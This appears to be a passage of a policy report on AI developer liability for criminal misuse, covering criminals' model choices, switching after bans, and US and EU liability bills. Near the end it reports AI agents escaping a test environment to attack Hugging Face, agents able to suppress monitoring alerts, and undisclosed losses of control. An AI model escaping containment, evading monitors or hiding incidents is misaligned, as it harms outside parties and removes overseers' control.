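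Liability for losses did not cause X's limits. When X imposed them, the Take It Down Act's duty to remove images was still four months away, and several governments were already investigating. Apple also threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report cited by Ding and colleagues. Because xAI owns both the tool and the platform, regulators and Apple could press one large company. Like Craigslist after the FOSTA vote, X also had a large business to protect.

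## Which AI models criminals use

X could limit what people did with Grok because its owner also ran the model. But someone Grok refuses can still go to a nudify site, and a scammer refused by one chatbot can try another. If criminals can switch models easily, making AI developers pay for misuse might mostly move it to other models. Most of the criminals researchers can observe use mainstream commercial models, often with stolen or resold access. A few offenders have switched models when a provider blocked them, but nobody has measured how many do, and providers cannot track anyone who moves to a privately run model.

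### Where criminals get their models

Some criminals open an account with a leading provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a gang, very likely in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for a romance scam. At least one scam worker asked it for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

Other criminals steal access to hosted models. A company that builds software on a hosted model connects to it with an API key, a code that identifies the account to bill. A thief who finds the key can use the model at the company's expense, and the provider's records will attribute that use to the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of the firm's Claude models from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a hacker who used stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and their suppliers. The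 hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

Criminals can also buy access from a middleman. The sellers of Xanthorox, an underground hacking toolkit, advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI. But according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini. Google then disabled the accounts behind it. Many other sellers also seem to depend on a few suppliers. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that 212 criminal AI services relied on just eight underlying ones. Cutting off one supplier could therefore disrupt many criminals at once, at least until the sellers find another.

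Finally, a criminal can download an open-weight model and run it privately.

| Source | What the model's developer can see | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The user's requests, perhaps under a false name | Closes the account, but the user may open another |
| Stolen key | Requests that seem to come from a real customer | Cuts off the thief, but may interrupt the customer too |
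| Resold service | Requests from many users mixed together | Cuts off many users until the seller finds new access |
| Open-weight model run privately | Nothing | None, because there is no account to close |

People who use a middleman may not know which model they are getting. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap "Claude" access but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. Anthropic also says that the Chinese developer Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi models. One of them, who probably had links to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance data about a single person and did not know that it was going to an American company. A survey of criminals' favourite models would therefore contain errors even if everyone answered honestly.

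### What criminal forums show

Hughes and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2019 booter study, looked for signs of real adoption in an archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that mentioned AI-related terms and began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They sorted the threads by topic with software and closely read about 3,200 of them.

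Forum members who had adopted AI mostly used mainstream products rather than tools made for crime. WormGPT, a well-known chatbot without the usual safeguards, never appeared in more than 25 threads at a time. Many people asked for free access to tools like it, but forum members rarely discussed whether such tools were useful.

Skilled coders used AI assistants for routine programming. Beginners gained little from them because they could already copy ready-made scripts. AI mattered most in work that criminals had already automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. The study also found encouraging evidence that providers' safeguards limit the harm.

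These findings suggest that liability for mainstream developers would cover most of the AI that forum members use now. They don't show what those people would do if mainstream models became harder to use, though a beginner's easiest substitute for a chatbot may be an older, ready-made script.

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked specifically at fraud. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum, and sorted the communities by the stage of fraud they deal with. AI came up often in communities where people share tools and techniques, but rarely in those about forged documents, attacks on bank accounts or money laundering. If what people discuss reflects what they do, AI developers could disrupt the preparation of a fraud, but banks would still have to stop the stolen money from being moved.

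Forum posts are an imperfect measure of use because people who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues set out to study the ordinary cybercrime underground, not organised crime groups or state hackers. Their main sample ends just as the period covered by Anthropic's report begins.

### What AI companies have found

Anthropic divides its cases into seven kinds of harm. It chose the most notable and novel cases, so they show what some offenders can do but not how common such misuse is.

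| Kind of harm | One of the cases | Other models or access involved |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Suspected members of the data-theft group ShinyHunters took data from about 200 customers of one software firm | The group used a victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks |
| Influence operations | One person mass-produced political posts in Kenya | OpenAI had noticed repeat offenders on its own platform |
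| Surveillance | A consultant built a phone-interception system for Mali's state intelligence service | The finished system runs on local models |
| Scams | A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps with AI personas | Other developers' models made images and suggested replies |
| Biological research | A platform gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic offers no service | The platform sent refused requests to a competitor's model |
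| Conventional weapons | A researcher in China built software for choosing air-defence targets | A self-hosted model ran alongside Claude |
| Copying of AI models | Seven Chinese labs collected Claude's answers to train their own models | One lab moved to models with weaker safeguards |

Of these cases, the dating apps are the most like the scams that banks deal with. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Customers saw about three fake profiles for every real one and paid to keep messaging. Claude wrote the personas' messages, while paid human workers handled the live video calls. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

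OpenAI describes seven operations: two scams, four influence campaigns and an apparent attempt to recruit people with knowledge of American government. In one scam, a Cambodian gang advertised a fake dating agency to young Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of them a month, though this estimate relies on the scammers' own messages. In the other, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money people had already lost to fraud. One of the influence campaigns, probably Russian, used ChatGPT for articles about African politics and Gemini for at least one image.

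Offenders who use several models may still not be able to switch easily. The dating studio gave each model a different job, so losing any one could have disrupted the business until it found a replacement.

These reports also come from companies with a stake in the subject. Hughes and colleagues warn that security firms have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. AI companies advertise their vigilance by publishing such reports, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs it accuses. But the companies hold records that nobody else has, and some of their findings are unflattering to them. Anthropic admits, for example, that Claude sometimes complied with requests it should have refused.

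### After a refusal or a ban

The best-documented case of switching models involves Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, rather than a criminal gang. Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of leading American models. It first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

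A liability rule that covered only some developers would encourage the same kind of move, towards whichever provider was least careful. But both of Zhipu's alternatives were hosted models from American companies, so a rule covering every American provider would have applied to them too.

The platform for virologists also changed models. After Anthropic blocked some of its requests, the operator routed them to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was using Claude again within days. In a separate case, safeguards on the stronger Claude models limited a bird flu researcher to two of the weakest. Anthropic doesn't accuse these scientists of intending harm, and it judged that the weaker models gave the bird flu researcher only limited help. A user pushed to a weaker model may therefore do less damage.

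OpenAI reports that in October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, but what replaced ChatGPT is less clear. According to the user's reports, teams in one province had tried the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The province also reportedly had 300 people working on such operations, who could have written the plan themselves. One account linked to the campaign posted five cartoons and labelled four of them as AI-generated, apparently with another company's model. The campaign attracted little attention, and most of the posts OpenAI found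 had no visible response.

None of these reports traces a banned scammer from one company's model to another's, though the Kenyan case comes close. OpenAI told Anthropic about users it had banned who later returned to its platform, and this led Anthropic to a Claude account that produced political posts in batches of 50. The same people may have used both services, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they turned to Claude because of the OpenAI ban.

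### Which crimes need the best model

A scammer probably loses little by moving to a slightly worse model, because success depends on much more than the writing. OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single ChatGPT request by a Russian propaganda network. The most popular, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least popular, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that audience size probably mattered more than the use of AI. It also thinks targeted adverts did much to bring victims to a fake dating agency.

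Criminals can also replace a hosted model with people. The dating studio and the Cambodian gang already mixed AI with human workers. If AI became harder to get, they could hire more staff, but this would raise the cost of each attempt and might make some scams unprofitable. In the channel model from the start of the report, the higher cost could reduce fraud even if every gang stayed in business.

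For hacking, the quality of the model seems to matter more. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the effort suggests that the criminal expected it to work better than a free model.

The trade in stolen keys is also evidence, though weaker, that criminals value hosted models. A stolen key gives a criminal free computing power and someone else's identity as well as a better model, so criminals might want stolen keys even if open-weight models were equally capable.

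Developer liability would therefore probably hinder difficult hacking more than romance scams, as long as hosted models remain clearly better. Copying hosted models could narrow the gap. Anthropic says that Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used them to help train its Qwen models. Some Qwen models are open-weight, and Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a copy. But it gives no evidence that criminals have used a copied model in place of Claude.

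### How many open-weight models are in use

The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days scanning the internet for Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models. Normally only the computer it runs on can reach it, but the owner can open it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that the scan found 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings.

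The scan counted machines rather than crimes, although Reuters presented the study as a look at "potentially illicit use cases". At least 201 machines, or about 0.1%, had standard instructions that remove a model's safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could see only the instructions that were exposed. But some of the owners may have been hobbyists rather than criminals.

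The scan also reveals little about criminals who run models for themselves, because a careful criminal would not leave the machine open to strangers. The owners of exposed machines may be victims, since outsiders can use their computers without paying. Censys' earlier article *Ollama Drama* described the known cases of such misuse as "anecdotal". According to SC Media, the security firm Pillar Security reported a more recent campaign against exposed AI systems.

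Security firms also count openly published models that carry labels such as "uncensored". These counts measure what criminals could download, and a single popular model might matter more than thousands that nobody uses. On the exposed machines, the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Models of this size can probably write a convincing romance message, but they are unlikely to replace a leading model for a difficult attack.

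The better evidence of privately run models involves governments. Mali's interception system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant who built it. The Chinese operation that reported using DeepSeek and Qwen was also run by the state and had hundreds of staff. Ordinary scammers could run a small model with far fewer resources, but these sources contain little evidence that many do.

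### What providers cannot see

A provider sees only its own users, so a move to private models looks like a fall in misuse. Suppose a provider finds 1,000 scammers in a year, each of whom takes £1,000 from victims. It tightens its safeguards and finds only 400 the next year. There are several possible explanations for the missing 600:

- They gave up, so fraud fell by £600,000 and the displacement ratio is zero.
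- They moved to private models and now take £500 each, so the ratio is 0.5.
- They are still using the provider's model but it no longer recognises them, so fraud hasn't fallen at all.

The provider's own figures are the same in every case. Liability could make them even harder to interpret, because a company that has to pay for the misuse it finds may search for it less thoroughly. Arlen made a similar argument about companies and their employees' crimes.

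The selection problem also affects the evidence on bans, because Anthropic can see banned users who return to Claude much more easily than those who leave. When it closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. This case and the virologists' platform are therefore weak evidence that banned users usually return to the same provider.

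Victims' reports are little help in identifying which AI models criminals use. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million, according to Sundriyal and colleagues. But a father who hears a copy of his daughter's voice, for example, can't tell which model produced it.

Providers could learn more by comparing records of banned users, as OpenAI and Anthropic began to do in the Kenyan case. That would show when users move between hosted models, but not when they move to private ones. To find those moves, investigators would need evidence from the criminals, such as computers that police seize in raids on scam centres.

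## Proposals to make AI developers pay for misuse

An American who loses money to a scammer can rarely make the developer of the scammer's AI model pay, and most proposed reforms would not change that. They mainly concern catastrophes, or AI agents that break the law without being told to. Nearly all of them would not cover a gang that uses a chatbot to defraud people. None of these rules has produced results yet, so any claim about their effect on crime is a prediction.

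### What a victim has to prove today

Claims against AI developers mostly fall under tort law, which lets people sue over injuries and differs from state to state. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them. Suppose a woman loses $10,000 to a scammer who used a chatbot. To win a negligence case against the chatbot's developer, she would have to establish four things:

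- The developer owed her a duty of care. This is probably the hardest part, because negligence law protects people from physical injury and damage to their property, but from purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The duty to avoid causing emotional harm is similarly narrow, which matters for fake intimate images.
- The developer failed to take reasonable care, for example by ignoring signs that an account belonged to a scammer.
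- That failure caused her loss. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), the victim of a bank login theft may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model.
- The loss was foreseeable.

On the last point, a court may treat the criminal's act as an "intervening cause", which breaks the link between the developer's carelessness and the victim's loss. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts increasingly do this only if the crime was unforeseeable. AI developers would struggle to argue that, because many of them have publicly warned about misuse. A victim's lawyer could cite the reports in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe scammers using their models as evidence that the crime was foreseeable.

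Judges can still decide that a firm has no duty to prevent a foreseeable crime. Courts have ruled that car dealers needn't check whether their customers have a driving licence. Some have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. States disagree about gun makers' liability, and they could come to disagree about AI developers' liability too.

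A victim has a better chance of holding the developer liable if the crime damaged property and the criminal needed the model. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a company releases a model without reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The company is plausibly liable because the criminal couldn't have done this without the model. A romance scam is a much weaker case because the loss is purely financial and the scammer could have written the messages himself.

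Courts impose strict liability on a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but they have generally refused to extend it to people who sell dangerous things. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). The rules on defective products, which are stricter in some respects, might apply if a model counts as a product, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

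OpenAI faced about a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT by August 2026. Most of the early cases Ramakrishnan describes concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or reinforced a user's delusions, so they are unlikely to determine who pays for fraud.

### Two bills about catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that the campaign group published in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. It would make some developers strictly liable for catastrophes that their models cause. A developer is covered if it has used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run and controls a capable general-purpose model. The bill counts any of these as a catastrophe:

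- 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to 500 people, in one event or from one developer's models over a year.
- Significant disruption of critical infrastructure.
- More than $1 billion of property damage over a year.

Under the bill, each covered developer that contributed to the model is liable for the whole harm, even if it took reasonable care. It can then recover a share from the others. The bill does not make companies liable if they only resell the model or build products on it.

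The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February as SB 3444, uses very similar thresholds to do nearly the opposite. It would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms", even if the developer was negligent, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a report on the model's risks. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to test its models.

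The Illinois bill defines harm more narrowly. Its definition covers only harm that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would not apply to a developer whose largest training run used 9 × 10²⁵ calculations, just below the computing threshold. The Illinois bill would not protect that developer unless the model's computing cost more than $100 million. Without that protection, it could face a negligence claim over a catastrophe for which a larger rival would be immune.

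Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they eventually cover small firms because computing gets cheaper. But better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Ball estimates that algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs three times the threshold today could fall below it within a year, so a criminal might not have to wait long for a strong model from a developer the rules don't cover.

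Another problem with the Future of Life Institute's bill is that it could make developers liable for models copied from theirs. It counts a developer as a contributor if someone made the harmful model by "distillation", or training on the answers of the developer's model, as Anthropic says Alibaba did with Claude. If one of Alibaba's Qwen models later helped cause a catastrophe, Anthropic might have to argue that its contribution was too remote to count, even though it never agreed to the copying. A smaller company that copied Claude and stayed below the computing threshold would owe nothing.

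### Proposals without a catastrophe threshold

The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would classify powerful general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It sets no minimum number of victims. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider how well its safeguards resisted misuse, how thoroughly the developer tested it, and whether anyone monitored its use. This test is much closer to negligence than the standard in the group's other bill. Companies that distribute or deploy a defective model could also be liable.

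Of the American proposals, this one could help scam victims the most. But the bill doesn't specify that money lost to fraud counts as harm, so that would depend on each state's existing product law. It also covers only models that can perform tasks across at least two areas, such as language and planning. It probably wouldn't cover a developer that makes only a voice cloner or an image "nudifier", although these are among the most useful tools for scammers and abusers.

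Rhode Island's SB 358 covers a different gap. The law professor Gabriel Weil helped design the bill. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, which may be impossible. Under the bill, they would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

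The bill doesn't cover misuse. If the user is a scammer who wanted the phishing emails, for example, the second condition isn't met, so the bill doesn't make the developer pay.

Ball proposes reducing developers' liability for misuse in exchange for outside supervision. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers that chose to join and met the standards would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball suggests that legislators could limit this protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

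| Proposal | Who pays | For what | Main defence | Which developers fall just outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, strict liability | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations | Catastrophes | The model didn't cause the harm, or the contribution was too remote | Those with slightly smaller training runs |
| Future of Life Institute, product liability | Developers, distributors and deployers | Harm from a defective model | The model wasn't defective, or someone else substantially altered it | Makers of single-purpose tools |
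| Illinois SB 3444 | Nobody, if the developer qualifies | Catastrophes from weapons or autonomous crimes | Published safety documents and no recklessness | Those with slightly smaller models, which get no shield |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | The developer | Wrongs by an AI system that no user intended or could foresee | The user intended or could have foreseen it | Those whose users are criminals |
| Ball's safe harbour | Uncertified or grossly negligent developers | Customers' misuse | Certification | Those that don't join or fail an audit |

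### Action in Washington and Brussels

In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

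Both proposals are about AI agents. A romance scam involves no hacking, so the Hawley and Murphy bill probably wouldn't cover the developer of the scammer's chatbot. The CLAIM Act might not either if the chatbot only drafted messages for a human to send.

The Trump administration prefers existing law to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the president's chief AI adviser, both favour holding developers financially responsible under existing law. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the penalty for failing to do so. The weakness of this approach is that existing law hasn't settled how far a developer must guard against misuse, so relying on it mostly means waiting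 for the courts to decide.

Congress might also override some of the state proposals. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to be covered. If that list is complete, Meta and xAI fall just below the threshold.

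The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault in using or developing AI had caused their loss, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Axios reports that the directive should make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so a European who sends money to a scammer can't use it to recover the money from the model's developer.

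### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack by the company's own AI agents, with no criminal user involved. In July, about 700 agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

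California is suing OpenAI under its public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. It could count violations in other ways, but the orders and the profits probably matter more to OpenAI.

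The case is at an early stage and won't directly decide who pays for misuse by users. But it does show how to avoid the problem of duty, because the state is suing under its own statutes and doesn't need a victim with a negligence claim. In principle, a state could bring a similar case against a developer that lied about its safeguards against scammers.

### One fraud ring under three rules

In a hypothetical case, a gang opens accounts with the developer of a hosted model well above the 10²⁶ threshold. The gang uses the model to write messages from fake romantic partners, and takes $10,000 each from 4,000 Americans in a year, or $40 million. The developer's software flags the accounts in March, but its staff don't close them until June.

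| | Future of Life Institute's strict liability | Illinois SB 3444 | Ball's safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule apply? | No, $40 million is 4% of the threshold | No, the loss is too small and people ran the scam | Yes, if the developer is certified |
| Can victims sue in tort? | Yes, under existing law | Yes, under existing law | Only if the delay was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
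| What would the developer probably pay? | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |

The developer would probably pay almost nothing under any of these three rules, although one would impose strict liability, one would grant immunity and one would trade immunity for audits. The first two would leave victims with existing negligence law, which rarely covers purely financial loss.

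Even a much larger gang might not reach the $1 billion threshold. The FBI put reported losses to AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at about $893 million, which would have fallen short even if every scam had used the same model. Many victims don't report their losses, and the total may have grown since. But the bill's threshold is for "damage to property", and a court might decide that this doesn't include money someone was tricked into sending.

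The rules differ much more if the gang uses the model to break into a hospital network and shut it down. The Future of Life Institute's bill sets no dollar threshold for disrupting critical infrastructure, so the developer could be strictly liable. The Illinois shield wouldn't apply, because people directed the attack. It would protect the developer if an agent had planned and carried out the attack without meaningful human involvement, the damage had reached $1 billion, and the developer had published its safety documents and hadn't been reckless.

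The strict liability bill would give large developers a strong reason to block attacks on infrastructure, so some hackers would probably move to models below the bill's threshold. That could still reduce the damage, since model quality seems to matter for difficult hacking. Romance scammers would have no new reason to move, because the bill would hardly change their chances of success.

### Should developers pay for all misuse?

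Weil's case for strict liability starts with how few questions courts ask in negligence cases. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to be equally narrow with AI, checking whether a developer used standard safety practices but not whether it should have built the model. This is Shavell's point about activity levels. Weil adds that customers can leave a developer whose products harm them, but outsiders, who include most scam victims, have no such leverage.

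Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability for misuse would cover far too much. A general rule would make a developer pay if its model taught programming so well that a beginner learned enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. It would also make a developer pay if its model made email so efficient that a criminal could send malware to many more people. Few people would think either developer had done anything wrong.

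Strict liability can lead a developer to block uses that benefit society, because the developer would pay for all the harm its model does while earning only part of the benefit. Suppose that answering a certain kind of question is worth $1 million to users, causes $200,000 of harm through misuse, and earns the developer $50,000. Society gains $800,000 if the model answers. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $150,000 by letting the model answer, so it makes the model refuse. Under negligence, it can let the model answer if a court would consider that reasonable.

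Shavell and Weil would solve this with subsidies for activities that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered this kind of question. Only a subsidy for that particular answer would change the developer's decision, and no government is likely to run such a scheme well.

Displacement makes Ramakrishnan's objection stronger. If the displacement ratio is 0.8 because most of the criminals can get the same answer from another model, refusing to answer prevents only $40,000 of harm, but strict liability still rewards the developer as if it had prevented the full $200,000. The more easily criminals can switch, the more strict liability over-rewards refusals. Covering more developers would reduce this problem because criminals would have fewer other models to turn to.

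Negligence rules also have a weakness, because a court might well find that a developer took reasonable care even if it missed a scam that was hard to spot. No single conversation revealed the dating-app studio's fraud, for example. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to look for patterns across thousands of conversations, but it might also lead the developer to ban all companion apps, because a ban would be cheaper than searching for fraud.

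### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, after some smaller accidents. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes these damages as a way to address uninsurable risks. Weil would combine them with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

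Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer could pay at most $50 billion, its expected liability is only $50 million, which leaves $950 million of expected harm that it has no financial reason to prevent. If the weakness that could cause the catastrophe also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first, punitive damages of $9.5 billion for that accident would add the missing $950 million to the developer's expected liability.

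Weil acknowledges that liability could give developers strong incentives to prevent the minor accidents that serve as warning shots without doing much about catastrophes. The proposed solution is to allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the minor accident would also reduce the larger risk. This is sensible in theory, but a court would have to estimate how closely an accident was connected to a catastrophe that never happened. The proposal would also do little about ordinary scams, which cause harm that a large developer could afford to pay for.

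### Whether liability discourages looking

Ramakrishnan's most important objection applies to negligence as well as strict liability. Developers know far more about their models than regulators, courts or outside scientists do, so society depends on them to discover the risks. But what they discover can help someone sue them. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

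In the hypothetical fraud ring case, the victims' best evidence is that the developer's own software flagged the accounts three months before anyone closed them. That evidence wouldn't exist if the developer had never built the software. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore avoid building such software, and might also publish less about the criminals who use its models.

California's suit gives AI companies reasons to disclose both less and more. As Boone notes, the state's case draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other companies may respond by disclosing less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, and the gap between 80 incidents and 27 is a warning that withholding information is risky too.

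Legislators could reduce developers' incentive to avoid investigating misuse. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would make developers keep safety records for at least six years, and a court could presume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, or that don't employ independent investigators. These measures would help, but a developer that never investigates has no records of an investigation to keep, and extra damages apply only after someone has sued and won.

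Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt. This is a change from a 2024 newspaper article, in which Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. Ramakrishnan now says they are emerging.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main tool, replying to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had given it a subsidiary role. Weil and Ramakrishnan both accept that governments know too little about AI. Weil would therefore let companies find the best precautions themselves and pay if they fail, while Ramakrishnan would make them share what they know. Ramakrishnan has the better argument on scams, because the provider's records are often the only evidence of which model a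 criminal used, and liability works badly if providers stop keeping them.

### The case for a safe harbour

Ball's objection to liability for misuse is more basic. Phone companies don't face lawsuits from victims of phone fraud, and electricity suppliers don't face them when criminals use their power. Ball thinks AI will become a foundation for other activities in the same way, so making developers pay for misuse would mean charging them for much of what goes wrong in society.

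The comparison with phone companies is weaker than it used to be, because Singapore already makes telecom firms pay for some phishing losses and Australia will soon allow similar claims. In both countries, this applies only when the firms neglect specific duties. A rule for AI developers could set the same condition.

Ball's argument about the cost of lawsuits is stronger. Victims receive only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. A federal scheme for people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85% to them. A woman who lost $10,000 would rarely find it worth the expense to sue an AI developer, even if the law favored her.

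Private auditors might compete for business by being lenient. To prevent this, Ball proposes letting the government revoke an auditor's licence for serious misconduct, which would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax auditor. But the government might hesitate to use this power if doing so would expose several large companies to lawsuits.

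The safe harbour also has to be worth joining. If scam victims can rarely sue a developer successfully, protection from their claims is worth little, and the developer has no reason to accept stricter checks on scammers in return. Certification might still help it win corporate customers, but Ball's proposal would work best as a bargain over liability if courts or legislators first made developers easier to sue.

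## Open-weight models and developers who cannot be sued

Most AI liability proposals assume that a court can reach the developer and that the developer can change how people use its model. An open-weight developer may be in China, and it cannot control a model once people have copies. Liability could still affect whether a company publishes a model, if the company has assets that a court can seize. But the best open-weight models now come from China. They are about three months behind the best hosted models on general tests and six or seven months behind on hacking, so holding American developers liable would leave criminals with a good substitute.

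### After the weights are public

Developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute. They can forbid misuse in the licence, but such a ban is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly banned it.

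Other developers also modify the models. By August 2025, they had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary that favours openness. Most of these developers have legitimate aims, such as adapting a model for medicine, but some remove the safeguards and others weaken them by accident.

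In a hypothetical case, a Chinese lab publishes a model, and an anonymous user removes its safeguards and uploads the modified version to an American website. A gang in Cambodia downloads it and uses it to cheat a retired teacher in Ohio out of $10,000.

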